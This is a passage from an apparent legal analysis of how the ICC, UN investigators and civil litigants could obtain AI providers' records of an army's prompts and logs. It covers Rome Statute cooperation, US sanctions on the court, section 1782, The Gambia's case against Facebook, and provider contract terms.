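Part 9 of the Rome Statute requires member states to "cooperate fully" with the court's investigations and prosecutions. Article 88 requires them to have procedures in their national law for every form of cooperation that Part 9 specifies. Article 93 lists the forms most relevant to AI usage records.

| Help under Article 93 | Possible use in the schoolteacher case |
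|---|---|
| Providing records and documents | An order for the ranking instructions, log-in times and contract |
| Searches and seizures | A search of the subsidiary's offices for staff emails |
| Preserving evidence | An order to stop deleting the unit's prompts |
| Taking evidence, including testimony under oath | An engineer's account of the complaint about mistaken identities |
| Identifying people | The name of the officer behind an account |
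| Any other help that national law does not prohibit | A technical explanation of how the model ranked people |

Under Article 87, the court sends requests through the diplomatic channel or another channel that the state chose when it joined, and where appropriate it can also use Interpol or a regional organisation. The state must keep the request confidential except where carrying it out requires disclosure. That duty binds only the state, so a prosecutor who wants the provider to keep the request confidential would still need a non-disclosure order under national law.

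National law also governs how the state carries out the request. If a country requires a judge's approval before police can read prompts, that requirement still applies when the request comes from the Court. But Part 9 of the Rome Statute does not require dual criminality for help with evidence, whereas requests between states can fail if the alleged conduct is not a crime in both.

A state can refuse to hand over evidence on national security grounds, and the court generally cannot ask it to violate another state's immunity. If a request conflicts with a fundamental principle of the state's law, the state and the court must consult, and the court must modify the request if they cannot agree. A state can also postpone help that would interfere with a different case of its own, but the prosecutor can ask it to preserve the evidence in the meantime.

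When a state wrongly fails to comply with a request, the judges can make a formal finding of non-compliance and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the body of member states that oversees the court. If the UN Security Council sent the case to the court, the referral goes to the Council instead. The court cannot fine a state or seize its files.

A Kenyan case shows how little this can achieve. The prosecutor accused Uhuru Kenyatta, who later became Kenya's president, of crimes against humanity in the violence after the 2007 election, and Kenyatta denied the charges. The prosecutor asked Kenya for his phone, bank and tax records, among others, and Kenya maintained that it had cooperated. In December 2014 the prosecutor withdrew the charges for lack of evidence. The judges did not refer Kenya to the Assembly until September 2016, which was too late to help the case.

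### A request to Ireland

Ireland is a member of the court, and Wilmshurst and colleagues suggest that the OTP could ask Irish authorities to seek a court order against a US provider's subsidiary there. They point out that Irish law does not contain the same restrictions on sharing content as US law.

Suppose the town where the schoolteacher died is in a member state, so the ICC has jurisdiction over the strike whatever the officers' nationality. On 20 March the OTP learns that an analyst asked the AI model about the teacher on 28 February. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, the OTP has about 10 days to have that prompt preserved.

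The Office of the Prosecutor can write to the provider immediately, but the provider may ignore the letter. The office should also send Ireland an urgent preservation request on the same day. Article 96 allows the request to be sent by any medium that leaves a written record, such as email, as long as the court later confirms it through the official channel. The Irish authorities would then have to find a power in Irish law to make the provider comply.

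The formal request for the records comes next. It must include an explanation of its purpose and legal basis, a summary of the facts and whatever Irish law requires. The OTP should list the prompts, logs, contract and support emails separately, so that a dispute over one does not delay the others.

The government department that receives the request passes it to the authorities that will carry it out. The International Criminal Court Act 2006 governs Irish cooperation with the court. Irish police would probably need a judge's order or warrant to make the subsidiary hand over the records, and the company's lawyers could object. If the police get them, Ireland sends the records to The Hague in their original language and form. Ireland pays the ordinary costs, but the court pays for translation and transcription, which could be expensive for a whole town's phone calls.

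Part 9 sets no deadline for any of this, and Wilmshurst and colleagues describe the process as bureaucratic and time-consuming. But because an ICC request relies on Irish law, it avoids the rule that prevents European production orders from reaching a foreign army's data. Wilmshurst and colleagues also suggest that EU states might issue European orders and give the resulting data to the OTP, but this would probably work only if the issuing state had its own criminal case.

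If the Irish subsidiary cannot retrieve the army's data, the OTP could send the Netherlands a parallel request for the recordings in the Dutch data centre, although a search there could fail because of encryption.

OTP staff could also travel to Dublin to interview a willing employee. Article 99 allows the prosecutor to take voluntary evidence directly on a member state's territory after consulting its government. An engineer might explain which company controls the data, so the OTP could send its next request to the right country.

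### The policy on cyber-enabled crimes

The OTP's December 2025 policy describes how the office intends to handle digital evidence and deal with the companies that hold it. According to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*, the policy creates no new crimes and does not expand the court's jurisdiction. It also imposes no obligations on companies.

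In CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, the law professor Joanna Kulesza summarises the passages on evidence in the Office of the Prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The Office intends to preserve data early by asking companies to keep it voluntarily and asking member states to compel them where the law allows. The policy treats intentional destruction of evidence as an offence against the administration of justice, whatever the motive. The Rome Statute allows up to five years in prison for such offences.

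Kulesza considers it legitimate to delete data routinely to protect privacy. An engineer who wiped the army's account after reading a letter from the OTP would be in a very different position from one who knew nothing of the investigation and let a 30-day schedule run. It is less clear what would happen if a company received the letter and still let the schedule delete the prompts.

The OTP also wants faster ways to get data. The ICC is not a party to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime or its protocols. According to Wilmshurst and colleagues, the policy proposes voluntary agreements in which states would give the OTP help similar to what they will give each other under the Second Additional Protocol and the UN cybercrime convention. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Second Additional Protocol)* (2022) recognises that providers need "greater clarity or legal certainty"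 about when they may answer direct requests from abroad.

An agreement modelled on the protocol could let the OTP ask the Irish subsidiary directly who held an account, and give the subsidiary a clear legal basis for answering. The OTP would still have to make a formal request to the state to obtain prompts. The UN convention provides little experience to draw on. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, November 2026) described the convention as untested and reported that states still disagreed about the role of civil society groups in its meetings.

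### What rights groups wanted changed

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor published its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* in March 2025. Most of the human rights organisations that commented on it supported the project. Human Rights Watch (2025) began by listing elements it wanted the office to keep. The free expression group ARTICLE 19, in *Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), welcomed the initiative and argued that violations of digital rights and free expression can themselves enable atrocities.

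The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, urged the office to make its approach consistent with human rights law. In a joint submission, EFF and Derechos Digitales, a Latin American organisation, also asked for guidelines on collecting and preserving digital evidence.

The final policy partly meets these requests, although the office may have already planned some of this wording. ASIL lists conformity with internationally recognised human rights among its guiding principles. The office promises only to explore with others whether clear guidelines on preservation would be desirable. That leaves a company without guidance on how long the office might want it to keep an account's data, or how to protect the privacy of uninvolved people whose calls are in it.

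### Voluntary disclosure and conflicts of interest

Social media companies have given evidence directly to the ICC, though Wilmshurst and colleagues report that practice varies between platforms. The Stored Communications Act generally lets American providers volunteer only non-content data and business records, and US sanctions may now prevent them from sharing even those.

Even when companies are free to cooperate, they generally prefer to have an order before disclosing an account's contents. An order gives them a clear legal framework and avoids setting a precedent for voluntary help. It may also protect them if the army sues for breach of contract.

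Voluntary disclosure is also less reliable when the provider's staff may have assisted the crime, because the company chooses which files to search. Its lawyers may not want to find an email in which a salesperson discussed the purpose of the ranking. A search under a national warrant would reduce the company's control over what investigators see.

The policy allows the OTP to approach such companies directly. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025) quotes the relevant paragraphs. The office may tell a company or employee about their alleged involvement, encourage the company to investigate internally, or warn it of the legal and financial risks of continuing. After such a warning, an employee who kept helping the army would find it harder to claim ignorance. But if the company passed the warning on to the army,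 its customer, the army would have time to delete files in its account.

The OTP also depends on technology companies. It stores evidence in a cloud-based system and reviews it with generative AI tools. In January 2024 the prosecutor thanked Microsoft for "partnering with us in this crucial work", according to a statement by the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2024). If the office investigated an army that used Microsoft's cloud, it might have to seek evidence from its own supplier, or investigate that supplier's staff. Wilmshurst and colleagues advise the office to review such conflicts regularly and make sure its staff understand them.

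### Evidence from national investigations

Prosecutors in member states can give records obtained for their own cases to the OTP. For example, if the German prosecutor gets the ranking instructions from the Netherlands through a European Investigation Order, the prosecutor could share them with the OTP, provided any conditions set by the Dutch authorities allow it. A state can also give material to the OTP confidentially under Article 93. The OTP may then use it only to find new evidence, unless the state later agrees to its disclosure.

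Joint investigation teams make this exchange easier because a joint agreement usually lets investigators from several countries share evidence without a separate request for each item. Ukraine and its partners set up such a team within a month of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It involves prosecutors from Ukraine and six EU countries, and the ICC supports it. Wilmshurst and colleagues report that taking part has improved the OTP's access to information and helped it coordinate quickly with those countries. Some states would have to change their laws before joining such a team.

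Eurojust helps to set up and fund these teams. It also runs a database in which it can store and analyse evidence of core international crimes before sharing it with the ICC. Eurojust cannot order an AI company to disclose anything, so a national authority has to obtain the records first. Eurojust's analysts can then use the database to compare them with other evidence. If the German prosecutor had the army's log-in times and Polish investigators had a witness who remembered when officers discussed the target list, the analysts might notice that the times matched.

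The OTP signed a separate arrangement with Europol, the EU's police agency, in September 2024. The arrangement gives the office access to SIENA, a secure network that investigators use to exchange information. Wilmshurst and colleagues recommend that the OTP also explore joining SIRIUS, the EU project that helps investigators request data from providers.

Under Article 93(10), the ICC may also send material to a state that is investigating serious crimes, but it needs the consent of any state that helped to obtain that material. For example, the OTP could give the German prosecutor a prompt leaked by a witness. The prosecutor might then use that prompt to show probable cause in a request to the United States.

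### US law against helping the court

The American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002 closes most official routes to records in the United States. It bars US courts and state and local bodies from cooperating with ICC requests, government agencies at every level from supporting the court, and ICC agents from investigating on US territory. A federal judge can issue a warrant at Germany's request, but ordinarily not at the request of the ICC's Office of the Prosecutor.

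The Act also makes it difficult for the ICC to obtain American evidence through another country. It instructs the United States to use its rights under mutual legal assistance treaties to stop other states from giving the ICC evidence that the United States supplied. So if the German prosecutor obtained the army's prompts from Washington, the Justice Department would be expected to object to giving the OTP a copy. The United States may have no such right over prompts that Irish or Dutch authorities obtained under their own laws.

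Congress included exceptions. The Dodd Amendment permits the United States to assist international efforts to bring to justice foreign nationals accused of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2022 Congress clarified that this could include helping the ICC investigate foreign nationals over the war in Ukraine. It also allowed ICC investigators to work on those cases in the United States if the attorney general agreed.

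These exceptions allow assistance but do not require it, so access depends on the administration in office. In March 2025 the United States withdrew from a separate centre in The Hague that prepares cases on Russian aggression against Ukraine. An OTP request for an army's AI prompts is unlikely to succeed under an administration that is trying to stop the court from functioning.

The Act does not generally apply to private companies. For them, the greater obstacle is sanctions.

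### The sanctions and the prosecutor's email

President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14203 on 6 February 2025. It allows the US government to freeze the assets of people involved in ICC investigations that target Americans, or citizens of certain allies, without their governments' consent. It also prohibits "US persons", a term that includes American companies, from providing funds, goods or services to anyone sanctioned. Karim Khan, then the ICC's prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned.

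In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Microsoft did not dispute that Khan had lost access, but it did not make clear whether it or the court had decided to cut him off.

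The incident increased concern about the court's dependence on American technology. In *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne discusses how the ICC is trying to reduce that dependence. The interview was published before the United States sanctioned the court itself.

On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury added the court itself to its sanctions list. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the aim as "crippling its ability to operate". The administration accuses the court of wrongly claiming jurisdiction over the United States and Israel, which have not joined it. The ICC says it can try crimes committed on its members' territory whatever the suspect's nationality, and it called the sanctions "an assault on the rule of law". Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a specialist blog,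 says the United States had already sanctioned 17 people or organisations under the order.

The Treasury issued four general licences with the designation, which permit some dealings that the sanctions would otherwise prohibit.

| Licence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 13 | Activities needed to maintain the court's operations, for 180 days |
| 14 | Certain telecommunications and enterprise software |
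| 15 | Pension payments |
| 16 | Certain dealings related to people the court has detained |

The 180 days end on 7 April 2027. The State Department presented them as time for the court's member states to make progress on US concerns. In *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), Anderson calls this a six-month ultimatum. The software licence has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's systems, according to *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik describes a Dutch newspaper report.

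The software licence may not cover an AI company that answers an OTP letter with an army's log-in times, because giving the court evidence about another customer is different from keeping its email running. The company's lawyers might regard the answer as a prohibited service. The sanctions apply to the whole court, so this risk exists even in a case about Sudan or Ukraine with no American or Israeli suspects. Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The company could argue that US sanctions law exempts information, but it would probably ask the Treasury for permission before relying on that argument.

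An order from an Irish judge puts the subsidiary in a stronger position. A company incorporated in Ireland is not normally a "US person", and it would be giving the records to the Irish authorities, not the ICC. But American staff who helped retrieve them could be at risk, and the executive order also allows sanctions against foreigners who materially assist a sanctioned body. The provider might have to choose between disobeying an Irish judge and risking sanctions.

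### Lawsuits over the sanctions

US judges have protected some people and groups who work with the court. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement of the order against two human rights advocates, finding that it probably violated their freedom of speech. *Trump's Sanctions Against the ICC Are Unconstitutional, Rights Groups Say* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that more rights groups brought a constitutional challenge in July 2026. Judge Jesse Furman has since barred the government from sanctioning two US-based organisations over their work with the court (*US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*, The Jerusalem Post).

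These rulings probably do not help AI companies. An advocate who sends the prosecutor a legal argument is clearly speaking, but a provider that hands over a customer's logs has a weaker free speech claim. The rulings also protect only the plaintiffs.

According to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*, three ICC judges have brought a broader challenge, suing to overturn both the sanctions against them and the executive order itself. A ruling on the sanctions was still pending in early November 2026, according to Balouziyeh (2026), in *[R]evolution or Devolution for International Criminal Justice?*. If the judges' suit overturns the order, American companies could again answer the OTP's requests for non-content data, though the OTP still could not compel them to do so in a US court.

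## What civil litigants and UN investigators can obtain

Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets anyone with a stake in a foreign or international case ask a US federal court to order an American provider to hand over evidence for it. Victims, companies and foreign governments can all use this law, but it does not override the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing customers' content. The Gambia faced that ban when it asked for Facebook messages to help prove genocide in Myanmar. UN investigators could not compel disclosure, but Facebook gave them about 1.5 million pages of records from the accounts it had removed.

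### Section 1782

The statute has three main conditions:

- The person or company that holds the evidence must live or be "found" in the court's district.
- The evidence must be for use in a proceeding before a foreign or international tribunal, which includes a criminal investigation in which nobody has yet been charged.
- The request must come from the tribunal itself or from an "interested person".

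The leading case is *Intel v. AMD* (2004). The chipmaker AMD had complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was breaking competition law, and it wanted documents that Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that a complainant can be an interested person, and that the foreign proceeding need only be "within reasonable contemplation". The applicant does not have to show that the foreign country's rules would allow access to the documents.

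A judge may grant a request that meets the conditions but does not have to. *Intel* lists four factors for the judge to weigh. Suppose the schoolteacher's relatives join the German prosecution, as German law allows, and apply for the provider's records.

| Factor in *Intel* | How it might apply to the relatives' request |
|---|---|
| Whether the holder of the evidence takes part in the foreign case | The provider is not a party in Germany, which favours the relatives |
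| The nature of the tribunal, and whether it would welcome the help | A German court would probably accept the records, but the prosecutor might fear that the request would alert the army |
| Whether the request is an attempt to evade foreign limits on gathering evidence | The provider could argue that the relatives are bypassing mutual legal assistance |
| Whether the request is unduly intrusive or burdensome | One account's log-in times for February are easier to justify than every document about the army |

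Two federal appeals courts, in New York and Atlanta, have held that section 1782 can be used to obtain documents stored abroad, but their rulings do not bind judges in Seattle or California. A claim of state secrecy can also defeat a request, as it did when Abu Zubaydah sought evidence about a CIA prison in Poland.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, clearly counts as an international tribunal. A UN commission of inquiry probably does not, because it does not decide cases. Congress has barred US courts from answering the International Criminal Court's (ICC) own requests, even where section 1782 would otherwise allow it. A victim in an ICC case could argue that this bar does not cover private applications, though the provider would still have to consider the sanctions.

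### What The Gambia asked for

In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ, alleging genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar denied the allegation and described its military operations as counterterrorism.

Facebook had already acted against accounts linked to Myanmar's military. District Judge James Boasberg (2021), in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*, recounts that the company removed 18 accounts and 52 pages in August 2018, with almost 12 million followers between them, and another 425 pages later that year. Facebook concluded that some with innocuous names, such as "Let's Laugh Casually", were covert military accounts. The company kept copies of what it removed.

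In June 2020, The Gambia asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to order Facebook to produce 12 categories of documents and communications from accounts linked to Myanmar officials, and the files of the internal investigation that had led the company to remove those accounts. It also asked for a company representative to answer questions under oath. The Gambia was looking for evidence of genocidal intent, according to the court's *Republic of the Gambia* decision.

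Facebook replied that the Stored Communications Act made disclosing content illegal, and that foreign governments had "well-established ways" of obtaining it. The second argument was weak because mutual legal assistance serves criminal cases, and The Gambia was suing another state. Facebook also called its internal policies irrelevant to a case about Myanmar's conduct. Opinio Juris' *The Republic of The Gambia v Facebook, Inc* (2020) argued that Facebook had exaggerated the scope of the request to defeat all of it.

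### Two readings of "backup"

The dispute depended on the Act's definition of "electronic storage", which includes copies kept "for purposes of backup protection". The Act forbids a communications service to disclose content in such storage.

On 22 September 2021 Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled mostly for The Gambia. Facebook had deleted the original content, so he reasoned that its remaining copies were not backups and the Act did not protect them. He ordered Facebook to produce the deleted content and any internal investigation documents that were not legally privileged, but refused the questioning under oath as too burdensome. The Point's *Govt wins case against Facebook at U.S. District Court* quotes him as writing that withholding the content would mean losing the chance "to understand how disinformation begat genocide".

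Facebook objected but agreed to produce public posts and their metadata, so Boasberg had to decide only about private pages and messages. On 3 December 2021 he reversed Faruqui's ruling on them. He held that a backup is a copy kept in case of loss, whether or not an original survives. Facebook had kept its copies partly in case a body such as the UN lawfully demanded them, and it routinely keeps removed material in case a user regains an account. Boasberg also cited the expectation in a 1986 congressional report that the Act would protect copies that remain after a user deletes a message.

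Boasberg's most persuasive argument was that Faruqui's reading would let a provider close anyone's account and then give the contents to whomever it liked. He called this an "on/off switch" for the Act.

The Gambia tried again, arguing that Congress had left foreign officials out of the Act's definition of "user" and that people who break a platform's rules are not authorised users. In March 2022, Boasberg (2022) rejected both arguments in *Republic of the Gam. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, noting that the ban on disclosure does not mention "users". Those who accuse an army of atrocities therefore cannot count on the army being outside the Act.

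### What The Gambia got

The parties settled the rest of the dispute. A judge approved an agreement that partly resolved the fight over posts and internal investigation documents, according to Mealey's *Gambia, Meta Settle 2 Discovery Requests Over Genocide Posts, Documents* (2023). A second agreement closed the case in August 2023, more than three years after the application (Mealey's *Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar's Acts Of Genocide* (2023)). Neither report lists the documents that Meta (formerly Facebook, Inc.) agreed to hand over.

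Some evidence from Meta did reach the ICJ. In TRT World's *'Most comprehensive genocide case ever'* (2026), Matthew Smith of the rights group Fortify Rights, a member of The Gambia's delegation, describes an affidavit from a senior Meta executive. The executive confirmed that the company had removed several pages, including that of the military's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, for promoting hatred and violence against the Rohingya. Hunt (2026) reports in *International Court* that The Gambia's lawyers spent much of a day at the January 2026 hearings on fake accounts that they said hundreds of military operatives had run.

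On 19 November 2026 the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide. Its judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has a section on the "Facebook military network" and includes anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (*Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)).

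### Prompts compared with internal files

An AI case would start from a worse position, because armies publish propaganda but not prompts.

| What The Gambia sought | What happened | Closest AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Private pages and messages | Boasberg held that the Act barred disclosure | Prompts, outputs and uploaded files |
| Public posts | Facebook agreed to produce them | Usually none, unless a user shared a chat publicly |
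| Metadata of those posts | Facebook agreed to produce it | Account names, log-in times and network addresses |
| Internal investigation files | Faruqui ordered the unprivileged ones; the parties later settled | Reviews of suspected misuse |
| Questioning of a company representative | Faruqui refused | An engineer's account of how the army used the model |

The provider's internal files may be the best target. If its safety team investigated the intelligence unit and wrote a report, the relatives could seek that report under section 1782 even if the Act protected every prompt, because the report is the provider's own document. The provider would probably black out any prompts it quoted. It could also withhold the whole report if lawyers had directed the investigation, because section 1782 preserves legal privilege. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of misuse they have detected, and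 an applicant could learn from these that a file exists.

Litigants and investigators could still argue that the Act does not protect the prompts. Boasberg's ruling concerned copies that Facebook kept to prevent loss, and it does not bind other judges. An AI company that keeps prompts for 30 days to look for abuse is arguably not making backups. The Act's separate rule for computing services might not protect those prompts either, because the provider may read them for its own purposes. Providers would resist this argument because it would weaken the privacy of all their customers.

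### What companies gave UN investigators

In its 2018 report, the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar regretted that Facebook could not supply country-specific data on the spread of hate speech, but the mission could do little more than publish that complaint.

Its successor, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), had more success. The Human Rights Council set up the IIMM in 2018, and it asked Facebook to preserve some of the removed material. In August 2020 its head, Nicholas Koumjian, complained publicly that Facebook had handed over nothing after a year of talks. The company made its first disclosure later that month and, Boasberg noted, had made 13 by December 2021.

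The disclosures were voluntary, but Facebook had strong reasons to make them. Its reputation had suffered badly over Myanmar, and The Gambia was already in court. A cloud company whose role in a war has attracted little attention would face less pressure.

Boasberg's opinion does not specify whether the 1.5 million pages included private messages. But public posts and non-content data were enough for IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), which studied 43 removed pages from July to December 2017. Investigators found that the pages often shared creators, administrators or editors, posted from the same network addresses, and sometimes carried the same material within minutes of each other. They concluded that the pages formed one network with clear ties to the military. Outsiders cannot see a page's administrators or network addresses, so that data almost certainly came from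 Facebook.

The same method could work on AI accounts. If the intelligence unit had bought its subscriptions through a front company, investigators might connect the accounts to a barracks by matching network addresses, without reading any prompts.

According to *ICJ*, the IIMM's page on the case, the mechanism shares information only if whoever provided it consents and the mechanism has checked that disclosure will not endanger anyone. It may also remove identifying details. A company can therefore give the mechanism logs but refuse to let it share them with a court. The mechanism gave both sides in the ICJ case, including Myanmar, nine analytical reports and 40 witness statements, so a provider would need to consider that the accused government might see what it supplied. The mechanism says the judges gave considerable weight to six of its reports because of its demanding methods.

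The UN General Assembly created the Syrian equivalent, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, in December 2016. It shares evidence only for proceedings that respect fair trial rights and exclude the death penalty. Much less is public about what technology companies have given it. Syrian civil society groups have been important sources, and 28 of them signed a cooperation protocol with it in 2018. Some of these groups had saved videos of attacks before YouTube's automated systems removed many such videos in 2017, but no outside group could copy an army's prompts in this way.

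### Suing the provider

Victims can also sue the provider for allegedly helping the army. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiffs could seek the provider's documents and question the engineer who handled the complaint about mistaken identities.

The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, so prompts would remain difficult to obtain. However, the New York Times won an order for ChatGPT logs. Plaintiffs might also argue that an AI company is the addressee of the prompts its customers send to the model, and can therefore consent to their disclosure. Accepting this argument would remove most of the Act's protection for AI chats, so judges may be cautious about it.

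Many cases fail before plaintiffs see any documents. In late 2021, Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion, claiming it had failed to curb hate speech against them (The Jakarta Post, *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, 2024). A federal judge in California dismissed the suit before full disclosure of evidence began.

In a Kenyan case, Abrham Meareg, an Ethiopian whose father was murdered in 2021 after Facebook posts targeted him, and others allege that Meta's algorithms promoted incitement during the war in Tigray. Meta says it prohibits such material and invests heavily in removing it. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled, over Meta's objection, that it had jurisdiction to hear the claim. The ruling did not decide whether Meta is liable.

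The Kenyan plaintiffs could use section 1782 to ask a court in California for Meta's internal files on Ethiopia. The first *Intel* factor would count against them, since Meta is a party in Nairobi and the Kenyan court can order disclosure itself. But if Meta kept the files in California and resisted a Kenyan order, an American judge might still grant the request.

### Proposals to change US law

ASIL reported that Faruqui called an update to the Stored Communications Act "sorely needed". The simplest reform would be to add international courts to the Act's list of exceptions. Congress has already added exceptions that let providers give content to the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse and to governments with CLOUD Act agreements.

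One version would let providers voluntarily disclose content to named bodies, such as the ICJ or the Myanmar mechanism. This would be quick, but it would leave the decision to companies that might want to protect a customer or themselves. It would also revive some of Boasberg's concern about giving providers control over their users' privacy. A stronger version would let a judge order disclosure under section 1782 if there was evidence that a particular account was used in a core international crime.

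In its brief in The Gambia's case, Facebook defended the existing ban as protecting the privacy and free expression of billions of people. An exception would put these at risk, because states on both sides of a case can use an international court. If The Gambia could have obtained the generals' messages, Myanmar might have applied for those of Rohingya activists, claiming the activists belonged to an armed group. An exception should therefore cover only accounts that officials or armed forces used for their work, and a judge should see evidence of a crime before approving a request.

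Even a narrow exception would expose bystanders. The intelligence unit's account contains a whole town's private phone calls, including those of people still living under that army's control. The court would need to filter the files before either side saw them, and some victims might not want anyone to see them.

The ICJ found genocide without the private messages that Boasberg had refused to release, which also weakens the case for reform. But the judges had evidence from witnesses, burned villages and years of public propaganda. In a case about how officers used an AI model to select targets, the prompts might be the only record of what they asked it to do.

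An exception for the ICC would face more opposition than one for the ICJ. Congress would also have to relax the American Service-Members' Protection Act, and providers would still need permission under the sanctions.

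## What contracts can and cannot prevent

An army can make an AI provider promise to keep its data confidential, but the promise does not excuse the provider from obeying a valid legal order. Contracts matter more when there is no order, because they can make voluntary disclosure a breach. They also affect whether the customer learns of a demand for its data and whether the provider may check what the customer is doing. According to leaked documents, Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon requires the companies to alert Israel to secret demands through coded payments. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry says the claim that Israel makes companies break the law is baseless.

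### Why a confidentiality clause is no defence

A contract between a provider and its customer does not bind the courts, and providers' standard terms reflect this. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which the company has since replaced, treat prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information but allow disclosure when a law, court order or administrative order requires it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain a similar exception. If the FBI served a warrant for the intelligence unit's prompts at Germany's request, the provider could comply without breaching either set of terms.

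Leaving the exception out would not help the army much. US courts generally refuse to let a private confidentiality agreement block a demand for evidence, because otherwise any two companies could agree to put their records out of reach. In a civil case, a judge might still issue a protective order that limits who sees the records. The army could also sue the provider for breach of contract, but a court in the country that issued the order would be unlikely to award damages for obeying it, though a court in the army's own country might.

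### When voluntary disclosure is a breach

A letter from a UN commission or the OTP is not an order, so a provider that answers one cannot rely on the exception for disclosure required by law. OpenAI's services agreement lets the company use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Giving prompts to UN investigators would not clearly fit any of these purposes.

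US law usually bars American providers from voluntarily disclosing content anyway, so the contract mainly affects non-content data. Anthropic's 2024 terms protect prompts, outputs and anything else a party "would reasonably understand to be confidential". An army would argue that this includes its log-in times and the volume of audio it processed.

The standard penalty for a breach is fairly small. The same terms exclude indirect losses and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the unit had spent $200,000 in that period, it could recover at most $200,000. But the terms also let the army ask a court to stop the disclosure before it happens, and a defence ministry that negotiates its own contract can demand much heavier penalties.

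Contracts can also lead to the loss of evidence. Anthropic's 2024 terms require the company to destroy a customer's confidential information promptly on request, except for copies in automated backups. A preservation order would override that duty, but a letter from the OTP might not. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers add an exception for information kept to comply with the law. They also acknowledge that freedom of information law may require the agency to release material that Anthropic has marked confidential, so a journalist or victims' lawyer might be able to get part of the contract from the agency.

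OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) allows emergency disclosure without legal process if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Stored Communications Act has a similar exception, but only for disclosures to US authorities. A provider that discovered plans for an attack on civilians could give the prompts to the FBI, but could not rely on this exception to send them to prosecutors in The Hague.

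The provider's staff are another source of evidence. A confidentiality agreement with their employer does not entitle them to refuse a court's order to testify, but it may frighten them out of speaking to an investigator voluntarily. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, helped force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

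### Ordinary notice clauses

Business customers usually want to know when an authority demands their data, so that they can object. Standard clauses require the provider to notify them unless the law requires secrecy.

| Terms | What the provider promises | If a court forbids notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms | To notify the customer promptly and "fully cooperate" with it | Anthropic does not have to notify |
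| OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* | To tell the customer about a binding demand from law enforcement | The promise applies only as far as the law permits |
| OpenAI's business terms | To make reasonable efforts to give notice before disclosing | The clause has no separate rule, but an order would prevail |
| Project Nimbus, according to the leaked documents | To tell Israel about demands | The company sends a coded payment |

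These clauses make it important for prosecutors to obtain a proper non-disclosure order. Under Anthropic's 2024 terms, only an express prohibition removes the duty to notify. If the prosecutor merely asked for secrecy, the company would have to tell the army about the warrant and might have to help it object. In a statement published by her office, US Representative Jayapal and Senator Ron Wyden said that agencies' own secrecy demands "carry no force of law", although companies very often obey them.

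A provider that receives a preservation request might tell the army that somebody has asked it to keep the unit's prompts, weeks before a judge considers a warrant. Section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act allows a court to forbid notice of a "warrant, subpoena, or court order", but a letter asking a provider to preserve an account is none of these. Before sending the letter, the prosecutor should check whether the provider tells customers about such requests.

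Providers do not always keep their promises to give notice. EFF says that in April 2025 Google received a subpoena from US immigration authorities for the subscriber data of a user named Thomas-Johnson. The authorities asked for secrecy but had no court order. Google complied with the subpoena on 8 May and told Thomas-Johnson later that day, when it was too late to object. EFF says its communication with Google showed that the problem was systematic. A government customer with its own account manager may well get better treatment than an individual user.

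Many large providers publish transparency reports, which count the demands they receive from each country without exposing any particular investigation. If a report listed 300 German demands over six months, an army with an account at that provider could not tell whether any of them concerned its account.

### The leaked terms of Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, initially for seven years, under which Google and Amazon Web Services built data centres in Israel and supply cloud services to its public bodies, including the military. On 29 October 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of its terms. The Guardian had obtained leaked papers from Israel's finance ministry, including the final contract, and the reporters also spoke to people who knew about the negotiations.

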